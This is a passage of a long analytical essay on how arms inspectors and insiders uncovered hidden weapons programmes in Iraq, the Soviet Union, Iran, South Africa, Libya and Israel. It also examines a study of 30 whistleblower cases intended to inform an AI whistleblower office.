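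The biological programme was harder to uncover. In 1991 Iraq declared a single research site, Salman Pak, and described its main production plant, Al Hakam, as a factory for vaccines or animal-feed protein. Inspectors first visited Al Hakam that September. In the summary of their report they wrote that there was "absolutely no evidence" that the plant was part of a weapons programme, but in their debriefing report they called it "highly suspicious". Iraq kept to its story until July 1995, when it admitted making biological agents at the plant. By then inspectors had evidence that Iraq had imported large quantities of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, and Iraq could not explain why.

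Inspectors missed another site, a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Dora, in Baghdad. In 1990 Iraq stopped making vaccine there, brought in staff from Al Hakam and produced botulinum toxin. UN teams visited between 1991 and 1995 and saw that the plant could make biological agents, but concluded that it was legitimate because its design seemed unaltered. They never questioned the plant's ordinary workers, who, according to UNMOVIC, must have noticed the change because someone else had started paying their salaries and builders had put up new walls.

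Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees like these about facts that might contradict a declaration. A worker at Dora could have remembered who paid him in 1990 without knowing about the toxin. He might have been too frightened to answer, or might have given a rehearsed reply, but the inspectors did not find out. UNMOVIC puts more weight on their failure to take samples at the plant, since samples could have produced evidence without anyone's cooperation.

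### Hussein Kamel's defection

In August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel left for Jordan. He was President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and headed the Military Industrialisation Commission, which ran the weapons programmes. Iraq then admitted that it had also made biological agents at Dora and at an agricultural research centre at Fudaliyah. Its declarations became far longer and more detailed.

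Iraq had admitted biological production at Al Hakam a month before Kamel defected, so he did not expose the programme by himself. But his defection put a well-informed senior insider out of the government's reach. Iraq could not be sure what he would tell the inspectors, who interviewed him in Jordan, and it probably chose to make some admissions before he could reveal the same facts in a worse light. A defector can put this pressure on a government even before anyone has checked his account.

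Later interviews in Iraq also produced information about motives, which samples could not have supplied. In December 1998 General Amer al-Sa'adi, a senior weapons official, told UNSCOM that Iraq had intended its biological weapons as strategic weapons and as a stopgap until its nuclear programme succeeded.

The episode left inspectors less willing to believe Iraq just as its declarations were becoming more truthful. UNMOVIC judged in 2007 that much of what Iraq declared after 1995 had been accurate. But Iraq had destroyed many of its records along with its weapons in 1991, and it said some of its figures came from memory, guesses or back-calculation. Inspectors who had just learned of two more hidden production sites doubted these figures and increasingly expected Iraq to prove that nothing remained.

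Destroying the records had also made witnesses more important. If no document showed how much anthrax Iraq had poured into the ground in 1991, the best remaining evidence was the memory of the people who had poured it, and the government controlled access to them.

### The right to private interviews

Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in November 2002, gave inspectors unusually broad formal powers over witnesses. It let them hold private interviews inside or outside Iraq and help interviewees and their families leave the country.

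UNMOVIC could partly check Iraq's roster of weapons personnel against names that Iraq had not chosen. Blix told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had supplied about 400 names for all its biological, chemical and missile programmes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003). UNSCOM had identified more than 3,500 people connected with those programmes, either by interviewing them or from documents and other sources. Iraq's list was about a ninth as long, and the 80 names it added after Blix complained made little difference. Some of the missing people may have died or emigrated, but UNMOVIC could still see that the roster was short.

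Inspectors knew whom to ask, but could not get those people to talk in private. By 27 January UNMOVIC had asked 11 people, and all had said they would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. The IAEA's three requests had also been refused. A week before the briefing, Iraq had promised to encourage people to accept private interviews, but Blix reported that the pattern had not changed.

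IAEA inspectors once flew by helicopter with officials of the monitoring directorate to a former nuclear site to interview one man alone. He declined, so they interviewed him with an official in the room (UN News, *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews*). Another man came to a Baghdad hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted that the official stay as a witness (UN News, *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*). In February a biological scientist and a missile expert both arrived for their appointments, but neither was interviewed because they could not agree with UNMOVIC on how to conduct the interviews (UN News, *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through*, 2003).

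### Fourteen private interviews

Three people who had earlier refused UNMOVIC's interview terms became the first to accept them, just before Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, arrived in Baghdad for talks on 8 and 9 February. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, called these interviews informative but added that nobody had accepted since. Others still wanted an official present or a tape recorder running.

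Blix reported in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7* that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for interviews and that ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the final count from UNMOVIC's report.

| Date in 2003 | Private interviews sought by UNMOVIC | Accepted on its terms |
|---|---|---|
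| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 14 February | total not given | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| Final count | 54 | 14 |

Blix counted people and Arms Control Today counted interviews, so the last row may not be exactly comparable. The acceptance rate was about 26% both on 7 March and at the end.

The timing of the acceptances seems more revealing than the rate. Three people agreed to private interviews just before a high-level visit, and seven more agreed in the week before a Security Council briefing. Scientists deciding independently would probably have spread their acceptances more evenly. Although the numbers are small, this pattern suggests that the government largely decided when private interviews could happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* cites reports that Iraq had actively discouraged scientists from private interviews before relenting by mid-February.

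Refusing a private interview did not show that a scientist had something to hide. The IAEA's first interviewees insisted on taping the conversation and keeping the tape, as ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March. The security service could ask to hear it afterwards, so the tape could serve much the same purpose as a minder. But even a scientist with no secrets had good reason to want a tape or an official witness, because without one he could not prove that he had given nothing away in hours alone with foreign inspectors.

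Besides holding private interviews, the inspectors talked to managers, scientists and technicians at their workplaces throughout the winter, often during unannounced visits. Until January there were sometimes five minders for each inspector. Iraq then agreed to reduce the ratio to about one to one. ElBaradei said that the IAEA kept interviewing people even under conditions it disliked because it could check their answers against other sources.

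### Undue influence and interviews abroad

By March there were fewer formal obstacles to interviews. Iraq seemed to Blix to be encouraging interviewees not to ask for minders or tape recorders. But he told the Council that conditions ensuring the absence of undue influence were "difficult to attain inside Iraq". He said he would soon request interviews abroad.

The Iraqi government could still influence a witness when no minder was present. The authorities could easily find out who had been interviewed, and might have told the witness beforehand what to say. If he had come because officials encouraged him to, he might also be following other instructions from them. ElBaradei was also worried about eavesdropping. Even if UNMOVIC chose an empty room in Baghdad for the interview, the witness would afterward go home to a city that Saddam Hussein's security services controlled.

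An interview abroad would get the witness away from the microphones, but if his wife and children stayed in Baghdad, the government could still punish them for what he said in Cyprus or Vienna. The provision on family travel in Resolution 1441 therefore mattered, but it left open how many relatives inspectors would need to move, because the government could also threaten a brother or an elderly parent. A scientist might be unwilling to uproot all of them, particularly if he had nothing to reveal.

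Moving the whole family would create a different problem, because the interview would then amount to a defection and the witness would have a reason to make his information sound valuable to whoever offered him a home. UNMOVIC reports that well-placed defectors gave incorrect or misleading information about Iraq, and counts the claims of the informant known as "Curveball" among the bad leads it received. ElBaradei suggested the simpler option of interviewing Iraqi scientists who already lived abroad. They would be safer to question, though many would have left too early to know about recent work.

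Inspectors withdrew 11 days after the March briefing, before they could properly test interviews abroad.

### Why nobody could believe the denials

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned former officials, including Saddam Hussein. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. Its witnesses no longer had to fear Saddam's government, although the Americans now held some of them prisoner.

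In the early 1990s, Iraq's control over witnesses helped it hide real programmes. By 2003, the scientists who said the weapons were gone were mostly telling the truth, but inspectors could not rely on their statements because Iraq still controlled the witnesses.

A scientist who knew he might be killed for telling the truth would probably have denied that Iraq still had anthrax whether or not it did. Inspectors therefore learned about as little from even an honest denial as from interviews in which vetted and rehearsed staff revealed no violations.

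Iraq's denials were not entirely true. The scientists' admission in 2004 about an undeclared destruction site showed that Iraq's December 2002 declaration had been wrong on that point. The Survey Group also found Iraq's account of its VX inadequate, according to UNMOVIC, and learned of a project called Jenin to fit a cruise missile with a new engine. Inspectors who suspected that Iraqi witnesses were still hiding something were therefore right, but the witnesses were hiding much less than many governments believed.

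Testimony gained value when inspectors could compare it with physical evidence. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs built to carry biological agents, and it began digging up the site. Arms Control Today reports that these excavations and earlier ones accounted for 128 of the bombs, and that liquid from two bombs tested positive for anthrax. UNMOVIC later wrote that only a residue of uncertainty remained about these bombs, "perhaps a very small residue".

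The IAEA had a similar success with aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Iraq said they were for rockets, while others suspected they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Inspectors interviewed the staff involved and compared their accounts with design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. ElBaradei told the Council at the same meeting as Blix that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges. Iraq's true denial became believable because the interviewees were explaining records that inspectors could examine for themselves.

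Nobody could do the same for much of the anthrax and VX, because Iraq had destroyed the records, but it eventually offered witnesses. In February 2003 it named 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, and lists for other weapons followed. Blix reasonably objected that a government able to name everyone involved must also have records of the quantities. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said that his staff had interviewed only a handful of these people before withdrawing. He added that such interviews might have settled some questions, but that the totalitarian regime had "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews".

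UNMOVIC calls proving a negative a "mission impossible" in many cases, and contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in. After years of Iraqi lies, inspectors expected more, and Iraq had no obvious way to show that it had stopped lying.

### How inspectors asked their questions

The inspectors also made mistakes, which UNMOVIC acknowledged in its lessons on interviewing. Many asked vague questions, hoping for a revealing answer they could follow up, but this "did not prove productive". Few knew much about interviewing technique, so the method depended on each inspector's personality and knowledge. Some audio recordings were impossible to understand, and some of the video was almost useless. When inspectors compared notes afterwards, they found they had understood the same answers very differently.

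Language problems also made the interviews less reliable. Many interpreters came from other Middle Eastern countries and did not know Iraqi usage, and few could interpret discussions of both missile guidance and microbiology. A mistranslated phrase could pass from one report to the next as an established fact. UNMOVIC also warns against treating an interview like evidence in court, where someone might pick apart a loosely worded answer and use it against the speaker or a colleague. Some apparent contradictions in the Iraqi testimony may have come from errors by the interpreters or in the inspectors' notes.

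UNMOVIC recommends that interviewers know the subject in detail, plan who will ask which question and when, and test the recording equipment just before they start. Such preparation might have led interviewers to ask the workers at Dora a specific question about their wages or the new walls, but it would not have helped a scientist who was afraid to answer.

The review also raises a problem that better preparation can't remove. Inspectors had to phrase their questions carefully, because a witness who made a mistake or accidentally embarrassed the regime could be in danger. A successful interview could therefore get the witness punished, so inspectors who took this danger seriously would sometimes have to hold back the question most likely to expose a lie.

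### Did the inspections succeed?

UNMOVIC concludes that the inspections were "successful to a large degree", and its best evidence concerns missiles. Iraq tried to hide some prohibited projects in 1992 and 1993 but halted them once regular monitoring began. It resumed prohibited missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Kamel and other senior Iraqis also told interviewers that the inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting its programmes. UNMOVIC also argues that a state could not hide a whole programme from a thorough inspection system. It was judging its own work and its predecessor's, but the missile record supports the claim about deterrence.

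Critics reply that the inspectors were less certain at the time than they seem to people who learned after the invasion that the weapons were gone. Blix's last report to the Council supports the critics. He had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programmes, but neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the long list of items unaccounted for. He warned against concluding that an item existed merely because it was unaccounted for, but he did not claim to have shown that it didn't exist.

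Both sides have a good case, because deterring a government from rebuilding its weapons is easier than proving that it has none left. Iraq's restraint seems to have owed most to inspectors on site, cameras, import controls and the threat of force. Interviews mattered more for proving that the old weapons were gone, but they achieved much less there. Most treaties would not give inspectors the same advantages. UNMOVIC points out that the inspectors' powers in Iraq followed a military defeat, and doubts that they will be a model for future inspections.

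More time for inspections might have helped. On 7 March 2003, Blix estimated that checking the remaining sites, analysing documents and interviewing relevant people would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". Inspectors could have questioned the people who said they had destroyed the anthrax, and compared their accounts with one another and with the soil at the dump. But Iraq's declaration omitted one of the places where it had destroyed biological agent, and the scientists who knew about it kept quiet until Saddam Hussein lost power.

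## The Soviet Union, Iran and states that chose to disclose

Like Iraq, the Soviet Union and Iran tightly controlled which of their staff outsiders could meet, while South Africa and Libya gave up much of that control. Inspectors learned far more from interviews in some of these countries than in others, and much of the difference seems to depend on who chose the interviewees.

### A secret shared by tens of thousands

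The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons. According to CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction until the Chemical Weapons Convention over 20 years later. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so nobody had a right to question Soviet scientists. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons work, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines.

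Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later estimated that it employed about 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000. If all 60,000 had known the secret, it would have had an even chance of coming out within about three years at Grimes's lowest leak rate. But Western governments had no senior insider's account until October 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Many of the staff probably didn't know what their work was for, and those who did lived under KGB surveillance and could rarely travel.

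Outsiders had a strong hint in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed infected meat and in 1988 sent medical officials to the United States to defend that explanation. Several American scientists found them believable. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues went to the city and asked victims' relatives where each victim had been before falling ill. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same Monday. The relatives knew nothing about weapons, but their testimony was useful because the government had not picked them and the team could plot their answers on a map.

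Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, finally described the programme after he defected to Britain during a trip to France. Like Hussein Kamel, he was a senior figure beyond his government's reach. He could tell Britain and the United States which institutes to ask about and what went on in them. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and he agreed to let their experts visit.

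### The visits of January 1991

The British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites, escorted by Alibek, who had helped prepare the sites. His memoir describes how staff moved equipment and disinfected laboratories, and how officials wrote manuals of questions the visitors might ask, with answers for the workers to memorise. The visitors were therefore questioning coached workers in the presence of one of the men responsible for the coaching.

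The preparation did not work everywhere. David Kelly, a British member of the team, later wrote that technical staff at Koltsovo in Siberia admitted working on smallpox, and that senior officials then contradicted them. Only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, had the World Health Organization's approval to keep the virus, and Kelly thought the officials never properly accounted for its presence at Koltsovo. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts kept the team out of the plague laboratories by claiming that quarantine rules applied. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, they said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

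Alibek and the visitors agree that the hosts lied. Alibek emphasises how little the visitors could prove, while the visitors thought many of the explanations were absurd and left more confident that Pasechnik had told the truth. Both may be right. The team knew from Pasechnik what the institutes did, so a story about salt sounded ridiculous to them, but inspectors without his account might well have accepted it.

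Interview programmes are meant to produce slips like the smallpox admission, which came from technical staff rather than a director. But the visits had no agreed procedure for pursuing a contradiction, and the Soviet government kept denying that it had an offensive programme. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

Less predictably, the exchange may also have helped turn Alibek from a minder into a witness. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to American sites. He says he had believed that the United States was running its own secret programme, and that he found no sign of one. He defected in the autumn of 1992. The evidence for the visit's influence is his own account, and a defector has reasons to describe his motives flatteringly.

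Russia agreed in September 1992 to further visits. Tony Lloyd, a British minister, later told Parliament that British and American officials had visited four Russian facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994. They never got into the military's own laboratories, and most of what outsiders know about those laboratories comes from people who left.

### Who revealed Natanz?

People outside Iran's control also exposed one of its important secrets. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The head of the IAEA visited Natanz the following February. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), Iran built its uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret and declared them only after the agency had learned of them from others.

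The exiles said the information came from their network of supporters inside Iran. Some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave it to them, perhaps because an Iranian group would attract less suspicion. American intelligence may already have known about the site. The group got the purpose of Natanz wrong, describing it as a plant for making reactor fuel when Iran was building it to enrich uranium. That mistake could have come from a source who had seen the construction site but not the plans, or from an intelligence service that had only satellite pictures or didn't want to pass on everything it knew.

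The inspectors didn't need to know who supplied the exiles' tip, because they could go to Natanz themselves. The source matters more to anyone measuring how often insiders expose violations. If a knowing insider told the exiles, Natanz is a major success for whistleblowing, although the insider went to the government's enemies and not to the IAEA. If Israel supplied the tip, it was an intelligence success. The public evidence doesn't seem good enough to count it as either.

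### Asking for Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

In October 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had adopted a policy of full disclosure. It then let inspectors visit places they asked to see, explained where it had obtained equipment, and made people available for interview. Iran also acknowledged that organisations linked to its defence ministry had taken part in some of the undeclared work. But it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, and the agency reported that Iran had not engaged with it "in any substantive way" on possible weapons work since August 2008.

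The scientist the IAEA most wanted to question was probably Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Other governments told the agency that he had been the executive officer of the AMAD Plan, a project to develop a nuclear weapon, and that he later ran the organisations that succeeded it. When the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on him in March 2007, it noted that the IAEA had asked to interview him about an earlier defence research centre and that Iran had refused. In June 2010 the Council reaffirmed that Iran must give the agency prompt access to all the "sites, equipment, persons and documents" it requested, but Fakhrizadeh still did not appear for an interview.

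In 2008 Iran submitted a 117-page assessment of documents that the IAEA had shown it. It confirmed the names of some people, places and organisations, but dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents and fabricated data. Interviews would have been an obvious way to pursue this, since a scientist whose name was genuine could have explained what he was doing when, according to the documents, he was working on a weapons project.

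Iran had a serious reason to keep its scientists away from foreigners. From 2010, assassins killed several of them. Fereydoun Abbasi, who wrote to the IAEA in 2011 as head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had survived a bomb attack the year before. Fakhrizadeh was shot dead near Tehran in November 2020 in an attack that Iran blamed on Israel, and an Israeli strike killed Abbasi in June 2025. Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of helping to expose scientists' names. Even an honest government might refuse interviews under such a threat, but the threat cannot explain Iran's first refusals to produce Fakhrizadeh, which came before this series of killings began.

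Fakhrizadeh also probably would not have revealed much. He had more to lose than almost anyone and could have prepared thoroughly. He might still have contradicted a document or another witness, but the smallpox admission at Koltsovo suggests that inspectors could have learned more from the engineers and technicians below him.

### Witnesses outside Iran

The agency found some witnesses whom Iran didn't control. In 2007 it interviewed a member of the clandestine network that had supplied Iran's enrichment technology, who said the network had also given Iran design information for a nuclear explosive. It also met a foreign weapons expert who had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. He was ostensibly there to help make tiny industrial diamonds, a process that uses explosives, but the agency had strong indications that his work helped Iran develop a system for setting off the explosives in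 a bomb. It confirmed his stay through three separate routes, including the expert himself. In 2015 Iran confirmed that he had been there but said he had worked only on the diamonds.

These interviews supported a much larger collection of documents. One government had supplied over a thousand pages of correspondence, reports, videos and engineering drawings, and more than ten others had added procurement records, travel details and financial records. Some of these governments had an interest in incriminating Iran, so the agency asked the main supplier where the documents had come from and how it had tested them. The agency judged the information "overall, credible" because the sources were varied and agreed on technical details, people and dates.

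On this basis, the agency concluded in 2011 that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive under a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some of the work might still be going on. It reached the first conclusion without interviewing Fakhrizadeh, but admitted that it understood the years after 2003 less well because it had less information. Current staff, whom Iran controlled, would have been the most useful witnesses to those later years.

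### What Iran's experts said in 2015

Iran talked more in 2015, when its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers required it to help the IAEA finish its investigation. The agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes written answers from Iran, followed by meetings with technical experts in September and October. Its account of how the weapons work was organised names Fakhrizadeh as a leader but mentions no interview with him. Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed as part of a weapons programme, but confirmed a significant proportion of the agency's information about the organisations involved.

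The meetings were most useful where inspectors could test what Iran told them. In May 2014, for instance, Iran said that it had developed a fast-acting type of detonator to help prevent accidents with explosives, and supplied a list of five accidents. The agency could check the dates without a confession from an Iranian engineer, and found that the accidents didn't match the period of the project and had nothing to do with it. In October 2015 Iran listed six more accidents from the right period, but at least one did not seem to involve a detonator.

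The agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a bomb in a large steel cylinder in a building at Parchin, a military site. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. Under an arrangement with the agency, Iranian staff collected samples there in September 2015. The agency analysed them and found none of the compounds it would have expected from long-term storage. Satellite pictures supported the presence of a large cylinder there in 2000, but it was no longer in the building. Iran had rebuilt parts of the site after the agency first asked to visit in February 2012, and the agency said this had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The inspectors' evidence made Iran's explanation doubtful but didn't establish what the building had been for.

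Iran refused to discuss metalworking that it said had no nuclear purpose, or certain computer models of explosions, which it described as conventional military work. As Daley would expect, the same questions could expose both a nuclear violation and ordinary military secrets. The agency nevertheless concluded from other information that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009.

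The IAEA found that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards without getting beyond feasibility and scientific studies. The agency had "no credible indications" of relevant work after 2009. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2025) notes that Iran had not fully answered every question. The agency's Board still voted unanimously on 15 December to close the investigation. The nuclear deal could not take effect until the Board closed it, which gave governments a reason to accept incomplete answers.

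In 2015 the agency said it had found no indications of an undeclared nuclear fuel cycle beyond what Iran had since declared, but later evidence showed that it had missed a site at Varamin. The agency began the investigation that led to the site in 2018, after Israel stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents and shared it with the agency. Iran refused access to Varamin in January 2020 but allowed it that August, and samples from the site contained uranium. In 2022 the agency concluded that the site had been an undeclared pilot plant for milling and converting uranium ore between 1999 and 2003.

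The people who had worked at Varamin presumably knew what it was, but Iran chose which experts came to the 2015 meetings, and the agency apparently did not know enough about Varamin to ask for anyone else. According to information that governments gave the agency, staff had also written down the programme's achievements when Iran halted it in 2003. Iran lost control of its paperwork, though it kept its witnesses under control for 15 years.

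### Access in 2026

The IAEA has since lost much of its access. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had still not returned to those sites by 19 November 2026. In the latest quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade.

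A second war began on 28 February 2026. At a Security Council meeting in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran says nobody can reasonably expect normal inspections while attacks continue, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from its state broadcaster, Press TV. Grossi maintains that an interim deal between Iran and the United States already requires access, while Iran insists on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

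The public dispute with Iran is about buildings and uranium, not interviews, but inspectors may need witnesses if they return, because a bombed tunnel may not show whether anyone removed the uranium beforehand. Few people probably know, and they could fear both their own security services and another foreign attack. Even if Iran told the truth about the uranium and produced a witness to confirm it, other governments would not believe them until inspectors found the material or good records of it.

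### South Africa and Libya

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. His government, like Iraq's, had destroyed many of the weapons documents, but it had kept operating records from its enrichment plant. It also let the IAEA visit the sites and talk to people who had worked on the programme. Staff could explain gaps in the records, and inspectors could check those explanations against the amount of uranium that remained. The agency found no reason to think that South Africa was hiding any uranium.

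Libya announced in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It gave the IAEA access to sites, documents and individuals, and the agency used them to reconstruct what Libya had bought and from whom. The documents included instructions for building a nuclear explosive, which the agency's experts first reviewed in January 2004. They had come from the same network that supplied Iran, so Libya's disclosure gave inspectors evidence about Iran that Iran couldn't withhold. When the agency interviewed a member of the network in 2007, it could compare what he said about Iran with what Libya had received, and it worried that Iran might have obtained a more advanced design.

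UNMOVIC wrote in 2007 that inspections in South Africa and Libya had gone ahead without incident and that the inspectors had accepted both states' declarations. Libya's chemical declaration was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared mustard agent and artillery shells that his government had concealed. South Africa was also selective. De Klerk's announcement concerned nuclear weapons, and the public learned most of what it knows about Project Coast, a separate chemical and biological programme, from later hearings and a criminal trial. A government can be open about one programme while still controlling what its staff say about another.

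### Do interviews work only when nobody needs them?

Interviews seem to have produced the most in the two countries whose governments had already decided to disclose. A sceptic could argue that the interviews added little there, because a government with nothing left to hide lets its engineers talk, and they confirm what it has already admitted. The decision to disclose would then explain both the openness and the good results.

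However, other states could not have known from an admission alone whether South Africa had built six bombs or eight. Its government had hidden the programme for years and had a motive to keep some uranium back. It let inspectors question people and compare their answers with the plant's records, which gave them many chances to catch it lying. A government that is mostly telling the truth but still controls its witnesses can be disbelieved and invaded, as Iraq was in 2003. Interviews can therefore be very useful to a state that wants to be believed, and a verifier should encourage such a state to release its staff for interviews early, before old lies and destroyed records make them hard to believe.

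The sceptic's claim is also slightly too strong for unwilling states. The staff at Koltsovo talked despite the coaching, and Iran's experts gave explanations in 2015 that inspectors could disprove. In both cases the verifier already had information from someone the inspected party didn't control, and used the interviews to test a particular story. Neither case suggests that interviews alone would have found the programme. Without Pasechnik's information, inspectors might not have gone to Koltsovo at all.

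This comparison has only four cases, or five with Iraq, and they are not a random sample. They are well known because a defector, an exile group, a foreign intelligence service or the government itself revealed the programme. The comparison would therefore miss any government that hid a programme so well that its staff passed every interview and nobody defected. Baker's review of nuclear arms control likewise found that the strongest inspection systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation. It is also hard to say how much the interviews contributed in the willing states, because those states opened their sites and records at the same time as they freed their staff to talk.

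## Insiders who came forward

Random sampling is one way to try to avoid relying on a handful of famous programmes. Beri and Baker (2026) used it in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, which aims to help governments design a reporting office for the AI industry. They found little published evidence on what makes employees come forward, so they drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers, and the other on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

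Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, reading interviews, news reports and some academic work. They filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, how it came out and the whistleblower's motives. They left a field blank rather than risk a wrong entry, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of five others is unknown, so the share is between 50% and 67%.

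| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | at least 90% |
| Knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing | at least 90% |
| Had some part in it | 20–33% |
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| First reported within a year of finding out | at least 67% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
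| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their careers | 43–57% |

The typical whistleblower was a man in his mid-forties with a good position in a large organisation. Half of the 30 first reported internally, but at least 83% eventually went to an outsider. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at the incentives of colleagues who had kept quiet. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to gain from lawsuits but still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Money may matter more than the 27% suggests, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Experiments can test the effect of rewards more directly.

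At most a third of these people had taken part in the wrongdoing. This fits Dentith's objection to Grimes's leak rates, that people who expose a secret often never agreed to keep it.

In 80% of the cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. In the 19 such cases with a known end date, it lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven, with two outliers of 26 and 38 years. Most of the whistleblowers reported the wrongdoing fairly soon after finding out, so much of that time probably passed before they knew about it or after they first reported it.

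### What a list of successes leaves out

In every case in the sample, somebody reported and the report had an effect. Beri and Baker name this as a limitation, along with the small sample and its bias towards famous cases, 73% of which occurred in the United States. The sample therefore has survivorship bias, because it leaves out violations that nobody reported and reports that had no effect. The same dataset could result from very different detection rates. If insiders had exposed 30 serious violations, the detection rate would be 75% if there had been 40 in total, but 1% if there had been 3,000.

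The sample was selected at random from the two lists, so it represents those lists but not all violations, or even all whistleblowers. People who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous, so the 13% figure probably understates how many want anonymity. All four who sought it got it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. The retaliation figure could be too low, because employees who expected the worst punishment may have said nothing, or too high, because harsh punishment helps make a case famous.

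Although 87% of whistleblowers had a moral motive, the share of employees with moral objections who report could still be below 5%. Estimating that share would require data on colleagues who stayed silent, which Beri and Baker collected but found too sparse and imprecise to release.

The organisations may be unusual as well. At least 67% of the cases involved an organisation that had already had a whistleblower, and at least 53% involved one that later had another. The NSA appears three times. Because the sample mostly covers organisations that leak repeatedly, it is very weak evidence about those that have kept their secrets.

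Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office offer rewards, protection, anonymous reporting and advice, and have enough staff to process the reports it receives. Their cases give good reasons to protect whistleblowers, but don't show how many more people would report if protected. Although 43% of the organisations in their cases were government bodies, most of the whistleblowers lived in a country with independent courts and newspapers. People who exposed secret weapons programmes took greater risks, and their cases are closer to what a treaty would need.

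### Mordechai Vanunu and the plant at Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu worked from 1977 to 1985 as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona, in an underground plant that extracted plutonium for weapons. He knew the processes and the rate of production, and he took about 60 photographs with a camera he had smuggled in. He had not worked on the bombs themselves, so his evidence was much better on how much plutonium Israel had than on what kinds of weapons it was building.

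By then, Israel had been running the underground plant at Dimona for about 20 years and had hidden it from official visitors. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that American scientists inspected Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. Staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. The director told the visitors that the reactor was for research, and in 1965 he said that its used fuel would probably go back to France. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), which counts nine visits, reports that Israel allowed the 1965 team one day instead of the two requested. None of the teams learned of the underground plant.

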